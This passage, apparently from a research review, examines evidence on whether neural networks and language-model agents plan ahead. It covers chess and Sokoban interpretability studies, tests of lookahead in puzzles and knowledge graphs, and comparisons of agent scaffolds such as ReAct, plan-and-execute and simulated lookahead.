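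This is strong evidence that the network uses lookahead, because changing what it represented about a later move also changed its first move. But the researchers had chosen positions that seemed to need lookahead, and they followed only one line of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found weaker traces of the player's third and fourth moves. In puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, as we would expect if it were comparing lines. The mechanism varied a good deal with the type of position.

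A plan inside the network doesn't always determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if its computation stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The researchers repeated the tests Jenner and colleagues had used and found that lookahead was working normally, so the network had found the solution and then chosen a different move.

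The correct move usually involved a sacrifice, and the last layers shifted toward safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had dropped. The search that supplies the network's training targets would have put 93% of its weight on the right move in these positions. The network therefore probably learned a preference for safety that worked well in ordinary games and carried over to positions where it was wrong.

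### Plans for pushing boxes

The clearest case of a plan inside a network that outputs one move at a time comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network design that plays Sokoban well. The network learns from rewards alone, has no built-in world model, and does several rounds of internal computation before each move.

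Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a model-free network plans. To count as planning, the network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. For each square of the maze, the researchers trained probes to read from the network's activations the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows on the maze, the probes' outputs formed routes from boxes to targets.

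The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start. The network's ability to benefit from this extra time developed together with the routes during training.

To test whether the network acted on its plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the activations to indicate that the player would never step on the short route and would start along the long one. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they altered. Random changes of the same size had this effect about 30% of the time. Steering a box along a longer route worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with at most 32% for random changes.

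*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows how a network of this design builds its routes. The network keeps a grid of numbers for each direction, and a high number on a square in the "right" grid means that the player will push a box to the right when the box gets there. One set of connection strengths extends a route one square at a time, so it encodes where a box ends up after each push, which is part of a world model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps so that another route can replace it.

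The network carries these routes from one move to the next. When the researchers erased what the route grids had stored at the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the remaining grids. They also multiplied the route-extending connections by 1.4. With this change, the network solved a 40-by-40 maze, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 mazes.

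This player represents an end goal as part of a world model and a plan that it revises as it goes, and nobody designed it to have any of these. To an observer, it would seem only to react to the maze one move at a time. The evidence is unusually good because the network's activations line up with the squares of the maze. Bush and colleagues also found planning in a network of a more ordinary design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment.

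### Rhymes and routes in language models

Language models are harder to study, because their activations don't correspond to anything as simple as a maze. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe a small but clear plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending with "grab it," and asked it to complete the couplet. Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit." When they inserted a representation of "green," it wrote a line that ended with "green," although the rhyme was lost.

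The model chose the end of the line first, then found words that led there. This is evidence that models trained on prediction can look beyond the next word. But the plan covered only one line of verse, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model can keep a target in its activations through hundreds of actions.

The study of GPT-OSS-20B moving through a grid is closer to agent work. The model saw the whole grid at every step and reasoned in text before each move. It did worse as the task got harder, choosing a best move almost always on the smallest grids (7 by 7 squares) but only 79% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. It made no mistakes on grids without interior walls, but chose correctly 67% of the time in mazes with a single route.

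Some of these mistakes may have come from the model having a poor map of the grid. Arghal and colleagues used their probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations and calculated the best move on the reconstructed grid. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been moving sensibly toward the goal on an inaccurate map. The figure probably overstates how often this happened, because two of the four directions are often equally good, so a wrong move will sometimes be right on the reconstructed grid by chance.

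The researchers then trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations, all at once, so it couldn't use one guess to work out the next. The decoder predicted sequences of up to four moves more accurately from activations recorded after the model had reasoned, but longer sequences more accurately from those recorded before. From these earlier activations, it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%. Random guessing would get the first five right about 0.1% of the time. The activations therefore contain a weak signal of longer plans.

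Decoding a plan from a model's activations doesn't prove that the model made one. If the activations contain the positions of the agent and the goal, the decoder might work out the route itself. When the goal is far to the right, for example, "right, right, right" is a good guess. Arghal and colleagues tried to rule this out by varying the size of the decoder. Larger decoders should have done better if the decoder were working out the route, but the middle size did best overall. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

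A model may make a plan that has no effect on what it does. To show that a plan affects behaviour, researchers need to change the plan and see the behaviour change to match, as they did with the Sokoban routes and the rhymes. In GPT-OSS-20B, overwriting every layer at once worked only at the text describing the grid or immediately before the answer. Overwriting the layers at the description is much like showing the model a different grid, so the result confirms that the model uses the grid, but not that it follows the plan the decoder found.

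A habit can still override a plan that affects behaviour, as it did in the chess puzzles. Something similar may have happened with the useless key. In a further test, Arghal and colleagues gave the model two equally short routes to the goal, one with such a key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% on the same grid without a key.

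## Tests of whether an agent looks ahead

Companies rarely let outsiders read the activations of their best models, so most tests of lookahead rely on behaviour alone. Researchers look for a situation in which an agent that predicts consequences and an agent that reacts to what is in view would act differently, then observe which way the agent acts. Most steps in a long task don't distinguish the two. In the date-library migration, both kinds of agent would usually fix the next failing test, so a finished migration is little evidence of how the agent chose its steps. The choice between the quick wrapper and the slower conversion of a shared file is a useful test because the two would differ there.

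Suppose an agent that looks ahead converts the shared file in 90% of such cases and a reactive one does so in 30%. Each time an agent converts the file, the odds that it looks ahead triple, so after five conversions they are 243 times higher. But these choices only show whether the consequences influenced the agent. An agent whose training stored the results of lookahead would make the same choices without predicting anything. To distinguish it from an agent that does predict, the tester needs situations that training can't have covered.

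### A tempting first step

The most direct test offers the agent a first step that looks good but does not lead to the goal. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, built many such tests from a question-answering task on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. The agent starts at an item named in the question and follows one link at a time until it reaches the answer. Suppose the question asks for the currency of the country where a film's director was born. At the film, the link "country of release" looks more relevant than "director," but only "director" leads to the answer.

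The researchers gave each question a piece of the graph that was certain to contain a route to the answer, so no agent could fail because a fact was missing. They labelled a first link as a trap if it ranked near the top on the score for single steps but made the answer unreachable, or much further away than another link would. They worked this out from the graph before any agent ran. Then they compared four ways of choosing links:

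- *Single step* takes the link with the best immediate score.
- *Beam search* keeps the eight best partial routes, ranked by their total score so far.
- *Shallow lookahead* follows each candidate link for two steps and adds up the scores.
- *FLARE*, the researchers' own method, simulates 16 routes of up to three links before each move. A language model proposes the links worth trying and scores whole routes by comparing them. The value of a first link is the average score of the simulated routes that use it. The agent takes the best link, then searches again from the new position.

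The results, averaged over three sets of questions, were:

| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Shallow lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search chose the trap even more often than single-step choice did, because it considers more routes but still ranks them by local scores. The difference between the methods disappeared when the researchers forced them all to start with a correct link. All of them failed when forced to start with the trap, so the first move accounts for most of the gap.

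FLARE also answered more questions. On the set with the lowest scores, it averaged 71.8% across four language models and two agent programs, against 59.8% for single-step choice. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE matched the much larger GPT-4o without FLARE in one agent program (58.1% against 58.2%) and beat it in the other (73.9% against 68.6%). In the 50 failed runs the researchers read for each method on each set of questions, single-step agents mostly failed because of an early wrong turn, while FLARE agents more often failed by going in circles or stopping too soon.

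Wang and colleagues support these results with four proofs. One is a version of the earlier proof that greedy choice can lose an arbitrarily large reward. Another extends it to beam search. If the agent keeps eight routes, an environment with nine decoys that all score higher at the first step will push the right route off the list. A further proof shows that in such environments an agent that also counts the reward one step later makes the best choice. The last proof limits this good news. If an agent looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps, and no single reward exceeds R, there are environments in which it falls short of the best result by at least

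R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For a task of 100 steps and an agent that looks three ahead, the loss is 24R. The environment places each reward one step beyond what the agent can see.

### Whether reasoning can plan

Wang and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning is not planning, and that better reasoning won't produce reliable long-range behaviour without explicit lookahead.

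They define "reasoning" as always taking the step with the highest local score. To prove that this method is weak, they take the scores as given and then construct an environment in which the scores mislead, so the scores can't reflect where the steps lead. If the scores do account for what follows each step, taking the highest-scoring step is optimal, as Bellman showed. A language model that reads the graph and thinks through several routes before it answers may score steps this way. The proofs are correct, but whether they apply to a particular model depends on whether its scores account for what follows each step.

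The definition of a trap also makes the result more likely. A trap has to rank highly on the same signal that the single-step method follows, so that method will necessarily choose traps often. The methods with lookahead could also follow links through the real graph and read what was there, so they had more information as well as a different way of choosing. An agent that can't simulate its environment so exactly would gain less from lookahead.

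The diagnosis used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. It and the other models in the main comparison date from 2024 and lacked the training in long written reasoning that later models have. The tasks were also short. Questions in one set needed only one or two links, and those in another typically needed two to four, while a multi-day software project may take thousands of steps.

The strongest reason for doubt comes from the study's own results in a different setting, ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. A reactive loop succeeded in 61.3% of tasks. Adding a tree search raised this to 73.5%, and adding FLARE raised it to 77.8%. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, which thought before acting but had no separate search, scored 77.4%. The researchers used 200 tasks, so the 0.4-point gap between this policy and FLARE is less than one task. They credit the trained policy with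 "partial" lookahead and acknowledge that reinforcement learning does its planning in advance. This amortised planning did as well here as explicit lookahead and better than an ordinary tree search.

An agent that takes a trap has judged the step without considering what follows it. Avoiding the trap shows that the agent took account of what follows, but not whether it did so through search, written reasoning or training. The study is good evidence that weak models choosing one link at a time miss consequences that a search would find, but weak evidence about what stronger models do when they have time to think.

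### The same start with a different end goal

Another test keeps the starting situation fixed and changes only the end goal. If the agent's first steps should change but don't, the end goal isn't influencing them. In the migration, one copy of the agent might be told to remove the old library completely, and another to keep both libraries working for a year. Many repairs would be right under either goal, so identical first edits would be informative only if the two goals required different ones.

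*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a puzzle that removes this ambiguity. Several branches of equal length spread out from a central point, and the target is at the end of one of them. The model has to name the first point on the branch that leads to the target. Nothing near the centre distinguishes the branches, so with five of them a model that ignores the target is right 20% of the time.

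The researchers tested how long the branches could be when a model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They counted a length as solved if the model did reliably better than guessing for at least one number of branches. A tiny network trained from scratch solved branches of three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B solved five after extra training on the puzzle, and GPT-5.4 solved seven after seeing some examples. Models trained only on branches of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step branches could solve some branches of up to eight steps. When the researchers trained models to write out the route backward from the target, the models solved branches of twenty steps, the longest tried, after only 20 rounds of adjustment.

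The limit of seven steps may come more from training than from the networks themselves. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small networks learned to handle at least 15 steps in one pass because their training mixed easy puzzles with hard ones. Still, the limit may explain why agents that write before they act can connect a step to a more distant goal than agents that don't. Passing this test is strong evidence that the end goal determined the first step, but it doesn't show that the model tried each branch and predicted where it led. Tracing a route back from the target works equally well, and the tiny network's internal patterns suggest that it did this.

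A related test has models do the same step for two different purposes. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) let models measure the heights of blocks with an inaccurate ruler as many times as they liked. When the only task was to estimate one block's height, the models measured it repeatedly. When they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, every model took significantly fewer measurements, although it needed them to choose the right blocks.

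To separate what a model can do from what it does, the researchers calculated

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

The full-use result is an estimate based on separate tests of each ability. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model using all its measuring skill would reach 17 cm. A model that reaches 16 cm scores 0.5, because it achieved half of the possible improvement. Most of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored below 1 on some tasks. A low score means the model had an ability it did not fully use in the larger task, so this test can detect a weak link between goal and step that a success rate would hide.

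### An outcome that changes in value

Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions by changing the value of an outcome after learning. In the classic experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness. A rat that presses because it expects the food will press less at once, while a rat that presses from habit will keep pressing for a while.

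The *two-step task*, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, applies a similar idea over many rounds. The player first chooses A or B. A leads to place X 70% of the time and to place Y otherwise, and B does the reverse. Each place offers two options that sometimes yield a treasure. Suppose the player chooses A but lands in Y and finds a treasure there. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded will choose A again, while a player who uses the odds will choose B, because B usually leads to Y.

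If Y now seems worth 0.8 and X 0.4, the values are

A: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52

B: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68

Researchers call the first kind of player model-free and the second model-based, because the second uses a world model. They distinguish the two by how often the player repeats a first choice after each combination of treasure or no treasure and usual or unusual move. People show a mixture of both patterns. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) gave the task to an early language model in a text prompt and found the model-based pattern over 20 rounds. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychological tests for language models, includes the task to measure how model-based the models are.

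Passing this test is weaker evidence of planning than it appears. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) trained a network with an algorithm that uses no world model, and the network's choices still showed the pattern that neuroscientists normally read as model-based. The network had learned a rule for reacting to treasures and unusual moves that gave the same answers as planning. *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* also points out that the task needs only two steps of thinking ahead, and that a player can go through every possibility. A model that fails probably isn't using the odds, at least when the prompt explains them clearly, but a model that passes may not plan at all in a task with thousands of branches.

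### Familiar puzzles with new names

A model may solve a well-known puzzle because its training data contained many solutions. To separate recall from planning, researchers change only the puzzle's names. Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle behind the Sussman anomaly, has become the standard example. Its renamed version, "Mystery Blocksworld," gives the actions and facts unrelated or misleading names. An ordinary planning program does equally well on both versions because it uses only the rules.

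Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the facts in Blocksworld puzzles. A language model produced valid plans for 67.5% of the puzzles with the original names and 40.0% once all the names had changed. It never refused to answer, and the extra failures came from badly formed actions and actions that broke the rules. Renaming left the shortest solutions unchanged, so the puzzles were no harder for a search algorithm. A decades-old planning score, calculated as if actions never made anything false, ranked puzzles by the length of their shortest solution with an average correlation of 0.93. It is therefore easier to estimate a puzzle's difficulty than to estimate how its vocabulary will affect a particular model.

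The best-known collection of such puzzles for language models, PlanBench, has become too easy. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, which can stand in only 501 arrangements, and need at most 16 moves. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, therefore generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models received the rules in a formal language and couldn't use any tools, and a program checked every plan. These are the numbers of problems solved:

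| System | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

The planner had half an hour per problem on one processor core. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. This result overturns the conclusion of earlier studies that language models can't plan, but only for problems where any valid plan is acceptable. Conventional planners remain much better at finding the shortest plan.

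Renaming a puzzle's elements hides the puzzle less well than the test's designers hoped. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the original puzzle from its structure, for example by recognising Sokoban in a list of random strings. It did this consistently in four of the eight domains and never in the other four. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, since it solved seven fewer problems after the renaming in both the recognised domains (97 instead of 104) and the others (134 instead of 141).

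Even so, solving these puzzles doesn't always require lookahead. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the goal stacks from there, which is close to Gupta and Nau's simple method and involves no prediction. In Sokoban, where a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, Gemini solved 15 of 45 problems against 22 for the best planner. But it was also behind in a simple elevator domain (36 against 45), so dead ends can't fully explain its lower scores.

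A model that still solves a puzzle after its terms are renamed doesn't depend on familiar words, but it may depend on a familiar procedure. A model that fails may only need more time. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery Blocksworld puzzle, far more than for the ordinary version. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more after the renaming and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

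### Estimating depth from recorded moves

The tests so far detect whether an agent looks ahead. Researchers can also use game records to estimate how far ahead it looks. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) had people play a larger version of tic-tac-toe, in which the first player to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board wins. The game has about 10¹⁶ positions, too many to search completely.

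The researchers wrote a program that plays in a human-like way. It scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and explores the most promising continuations first. It drops weak continuations and sometimes overlooks a pattern. The researchers adjusted the program's settings for each person to match that person's recorded moves as closely as possible. A person's estimated planning depth is the length of the best line of play that the adjusted program finds.

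The program predicted about 41% of people's moves in games it hadn't seen, far more than chance. It also predicted how long they took to move and, in part, which squares they looked at. The estimated planning depth was between four and six moves, counting both players' moves, and grew by about a quarter of a move per session over five practice sessions. Players improved by 90 rating points in total, of which the researchers attributed 36 to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention.

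They caution that a depth of five doesn't mean five equally definite moves, because the later ones are vaguer. The program also tends to keep searching after its choice has settled, and a version that stops earlier gives lower estimates. The improvement with practice appears with both versions, so it is more reliable than the estimated depth.

How far people look ahead also depends on the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's first attempts at puzzles with the choices of planners that looked from one to eight steps ahead. The best match was usually the planner that looked just far enough ahead to solve the puzzle. A low estimate of planning depth may therefore mean that the problem didn't require looking further ahead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* found that beginners think ahead only briefly, so a comparison between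 people and models depends on how experienced the people are.

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) held a tournament of the same game among 27 language models. For the 14 models whose full written reasoning was available, they used GPT-5 to list every line of play that each model considered. The deepest line averaged between 1.00 and 3.48 moves, depending on the model. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but after the researchers controlled for this, looking deeper had no measurable effect on winning.

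They then tested which parts of the reasoning predicted the chosen move. One formula carried scores back from the ends of the lines of play, assuming that each player picks the best reply. A second scored only the position right after the first move. The second formula predicted the moves better for every model. When only one formula was right, it was the second in 1,236 cases and the first in 512.

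The researchers also deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had them choose again, and found that the models mostly didn't use the lookahead they wrote out. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences cut this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper lines of play as well cut it by at most another 2.1 points.

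This is the best evidence that a model can write out lookahead without using it to choose its moves, though the results can be read more charitably. Scoring an opponent's three in a row as dangerous already includes a little lookahead, and the models that gave such threats more weight won more games. Chen and colleagues also suggest that ignoring distant positions may be sensible for a model that often predicts them wrongly. The study covers one game and excludes the strongest models, because their makers publish only summaries of the reasoning.

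The depth figures for people and models also aren't directly comparable. The human depth comes from fitting a program to people's moves, and the models' depth comes from counting what they wrote. A network can look ahead without writing anything, as the chess network did, so the count may miss some of the models' lookahead. Fitting the same program to the models' moves alone would put both depths on the same scale, and would also work for models whose reasoning is hidden.

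## Explicit plans compared with step-by-step loops in language-model agents

In the four-in-a-row tournament, language models wrote out several moves ahead but mostly chose their next move without using this lookahead. A scaffold can require a model to write a plan, force it to follow the plan's steps, or let it pick one action at a time. Running the same model in different scaffolds is therefore the most direct way to measure what an explicit plan adds.

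### One errand under four designs

In *ReAcTree*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has to bring one pudding and one juice to the coffee table of a simulated house. The agent learns what a cupboard contains only by opening it. Suppose the pudding is in a kitchen cupboard and the juice is in a bedroom.

Most reactive loops follow a pattern called *ReAct* (short for "reason and act"), which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced. The model writes a thought, which is a short piece of reasoning, and then an action. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the prompt. Choi and colleagues write this as

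a_t ~ p(· | P, g, c_t)

which means that the model p samples its next action a_t given the instructions and worked examples P, the goal g, and the record c_t of actions and observations so far. The errand might go like this:

1. The model writes that food is usually in the kitchen and goes there. The observation lists a fridge and two cupboards.
2. It opens the first cupboard, sees the pudding and picks it up.
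3. It opens the fridge and the second cupboard and finds no juice.
4. It writes that the juice must be in another room, searches the house and finds it in the bedroom.
5. It takes both to the coffee table.

The fourth step is not guaranteed. On a similar errand, a loop running Qwen 2.5 72B never left the kitchen, although the wine it needed was in a bedroom. Every prompt included the end goal, but the model did not work out where to search next.

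In plan-and-execute, a planner first writes the whole list of steps: go to the kitchen, take the pudding from the cupboard, take the juice from the fridge, put both on the coffee table. An executor then carries them out. If the fridge has no juice, the errand fails unless the planner is told of the failure and replaces the remaining steps, for example with a search of the other rooms. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, note that the executor can be a smaller model, ordinary code, or a ReAct loop that works on one step of the plan.

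ReAcTree builds a tree of subtasks as it goes. The first agent splits the errand into "move the pudding" and "move the juice," and a new agent handles each. Any agent can split its subgoal further and choose how to combine the parts. A *sequence* stops as soon as one part fails, a *fallback* tries the parts in order until one succeeds, and a *parallel* group attempts every part even if some fail. The juice agent could use a fallback to search the kitchen, then the living room, then the bedroom.

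A lookahead scaffold adds a prediction before each action. The model proposes several actions, such as opening the fridge or going to the bedroom. A world model, usually a second language model, predicts what the agent would see after each, and the agent takes the action with the best predicted result. FLARE, for example, simulated routes through a knowledge graph. Lookahead helps the agent find the juice only if the world model can predict, at least roughly, where people leave juice.

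### Scaffolds that beat the loop

Choi and colleagues tested ReAcTree on 100 household tasks. They gave both designs two kinds of memory. One held examples from earlier successful runs, and the scaffold picked those most similar to the current goal. The other recorded where the agent had seen each object. These are the percentages of tasks that two sizes of Qwen 2.5 completed:

| Design | 7B model | 72B model |
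|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no memory | 7 | 13 |
| ReAcTree, no memory | 2 | 31 |
| ReAct, both memories | 13 | 31 |
| ReAcTree, both memories | 37 | 61 |

The large model did much better with the tree in either case. The small model did worse with the tree until it was given suitable examples, perhaps because the tree's format is harder to follow. The tree retrieves examples of single subgoals, such as finding and picking up a juice, while the loop retrieves examples of whole errands, so part of the tree's advantage may come from better examples to copy.

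Fallbacks also contributed to the 72B model's success rate, which fell from 61% to 46% when the researchers allowed only sequences. A planner that wrote the whole plan in advance, without fallbacks, did far worse, completing at most 1% of tasks with any of the seven models tested.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of having a plan separately from the effect of following it. They ran three models with the same tools and budgets in a plain ReAct loop, in a ReAct loop with the model's own plan in the prompt, and in programs that enforced the plan's structure. On ALFWorld household chores, the success rate was 48% with the plan only in the prompt and 92% with its structure enforced. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs that people had screened for clarity, the rates were 36% and 44%.

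Agents often departed from a plan that was only in the prompt. On three of the four sets of tasks, they carried out the listed steps in order in only 22% to 45% of runs, although the test allowed extra actions in between. They followed long plans least often. With Gemma-4-26B on the household chores, the loop followed about half of the plans with four or five steps, but only 5% of those with six or seven.

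The jump to 92% probably overstates how much a plan helps, because the program that did best on the household chores gets more than one try. It writes several plans, carries out each separately and keeps the run that a judge rates highest. The eight-point gain on SWE-bench, where dividing the work into subgoals did best, is a better guide to how much enforcement helps.

A scaffold can also enforce a goal without a full list of steps. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds a *goal stack* to ReAct, with the task at the bottom and the current subgoal on top. The scaffold makes extra calls to the same model to check whether the subgoal serves the task and whether the agent can do it yet. If another step is needed first, the scaffold puts that step on top of the stack. If the subgoal was a mistake, the scaffold removes it and returns to the goal below.

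In one test, an agent running Qwen3.5-9B had to settle a shared dinner bill through a payment app. The plain loop called the payment service without logging in, got an error, and tried one variation after another until it ran out of steps. With the goal stack, the first error led the agent to add logging in as a subgoal, and the payments then went through. The stack can also lower performance. On the easier tasks in AppWorld, a test that simulates apps for email, payments and shopping, GPT-4o completed 39.3% with the stack but without the call that diagnoses repeated failures, compared with 48.8% with the plain loop.

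### Loops that beat the scaffold

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, compared ReAct, a single step-by-step loop, with plan-and-execute on AppWorld, using GPT-4o for both. They put solved tasks into the prompts as examples. Plan-and-execute could use more examples, because the record of one subtask is much shorter than the record of a whole task, but it never matched ReAct. The researchers think the planner made mistakes because it divided the task before it had tried any of the apps.

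Two well-matched example solutions raised the loop's success rate from 35.1% to 65.8%, without any separate plan. This fits the case for imitation, since the model could copy the order of work from tasks that GPT-4o had completed in earlier runs.

*Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wang, Peng and Wang, 2026) compares several scaffolds running the model GPT-5.6-luna. On the 300 software repairs in *SWE-bench Lite*, ReAct, a step-by-step loop, solved 60.3% of the tasks with a median of 15 model calls. A scaffold that divides the work into subtasks and plans each one separately solved 22.3%, with 86 calls and 8.4 times as many tokens. ReAct also did better, by 10.8% to 6.9%, on shopping and travel problems with many constraints, where a planner should have the advantage.

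However, the researchers had reconstructed the planning scaffold themselves and were comparing it with their own new system. With a second model, 78% of the scaffold's failed repairs that they could assess contained no patch, so it may have failed to submit patches rather than planned badly. The researchers' system, which left planning to the loop and only reorganised the evidence in its prompt, solved 64.7%.

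Minimal coding agents are a simpler test of how much scaffolding a model needs. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line, where it issues one command per turn (*ProgramBench*, 2026). This is enough to solve more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents. The study concludes that most of the scaffolding in commercial agents is overhead if the only aim is a benchmark score. But it adds that this scaffolding also prevents destructive actions, recovers from errors and controls costs, which benchmarks don't reward.

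*AgentBetta* (2026) reports a small pilot that ran each agent twice on eight software repairs, under a strict limit on model calls. SWE-agent, which has special tools for finding and editing code, succeeded in 12 of 16 runs, and a ReAct loop succeeded in none. But SWE-agent's distinguishing feature is its tools, so even a larger version of this pilot would be weak evidence for plans.

### What simulated lookahead buys

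Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, tested lookahead in WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent has to buy a product that matches a description. At each step the agent proposed five actions, a world model predicted the page each would lead to, and the agent chose one. Over 200 tasks, the success rate rose from 14.5% to 25.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 19.0% to 26.5% for GPT-4o. Each step took seven model calls instead of one.

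Most of the gain came from looking ahead at all, although Huang and colleagues mainly wanted to show that their way of training world models was better than the usual one. With a world model trained the usual way, the two agents already completed 24.0% and 26.0% of the tasks. The better training added three successful purchases for Qwen3-8B and one for GPT-4o. The world models had also learned from a large collection of recorded shopping sessions, so lookahead gave the agents knowledge about the store that the plain loop didn't have. This makes it harder to say how much looking ahead itself contributed. GPT-5 in a plain loop completed 39.0% of the tasks, more than either of the other models with lookahead.

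Looking too far ahead can make an agent less successful. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold in which the agent decides at each step how far ahead to simulate, then reflects on the predicted outcome before acting. With this scaffold, Qwen3-8B's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 19.3% to 41.4% without further training of the agent. The gain came mostly from chores that involve moving one or two objects, while success on chores that involve heating something stayed at 12.5%. The world model's predictions became less accurate with each further step, and when the agent always simulated the same number of steps, success peaked at three.

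Training improved the same model more than lookahead did. An agent trained on expert examples and on predicting results completed 82.1% of the chores without simulating anything when it acted. An agent also trained to recognise when to look ahead completed 88.6%. Most of the benefit in this environment was available through amortised planning.

### Whether better models need explicit plans less

If models learn to plan for themselves, scaffolds should help them less as they improve. The goal stack was tested with three models of very different ability, and the first number in each cell is the success rate of the plain loop:

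| Model | AppWorld, harder tasks | ALFWorld chores | ScienceWorld experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6% → 30.7% | 81.3% → 87.3% | 33.2% → 47.4% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% → 31.7% | 85.1% → 94.8% | 50.7% → 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% → 60.0% | 84.3% → 94.8% | 57.8% → 71.6% |

Only AppWorld shows the expected pattern, with a gain of 22 points for the smallest model and 4 points or less for the others. On the household chores, the two larger models gained more than the smallest one. On the simulated science experiments, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained about as much as Qwen3.5-9B.

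Recent coding results fit the prediction better. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models in three scaffolds on 642 difficult software tasks. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but by 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. The choice of scaffold affected cost more than accuracy. However, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve more than 95% of these tasks in mini-SWE-agent, so a better scaffold could raise their scores only slightly.

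Very weak models may gain nothing from planning, because a plan helps only if the model can write a sensible one and follow it. In *HiPER* (2026), before reinforcement learning, a model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 8.3% of the ALFWorld chores with ReAct prompts and 2.9% when prompted to plan first. After reinforcement learning, planning first was better by 4.4 or 13.1 points, depending on the learning method. The benefit of planning may therefore rise with ability and later fall, but none of these studies tests enough models on one task to confirm this.

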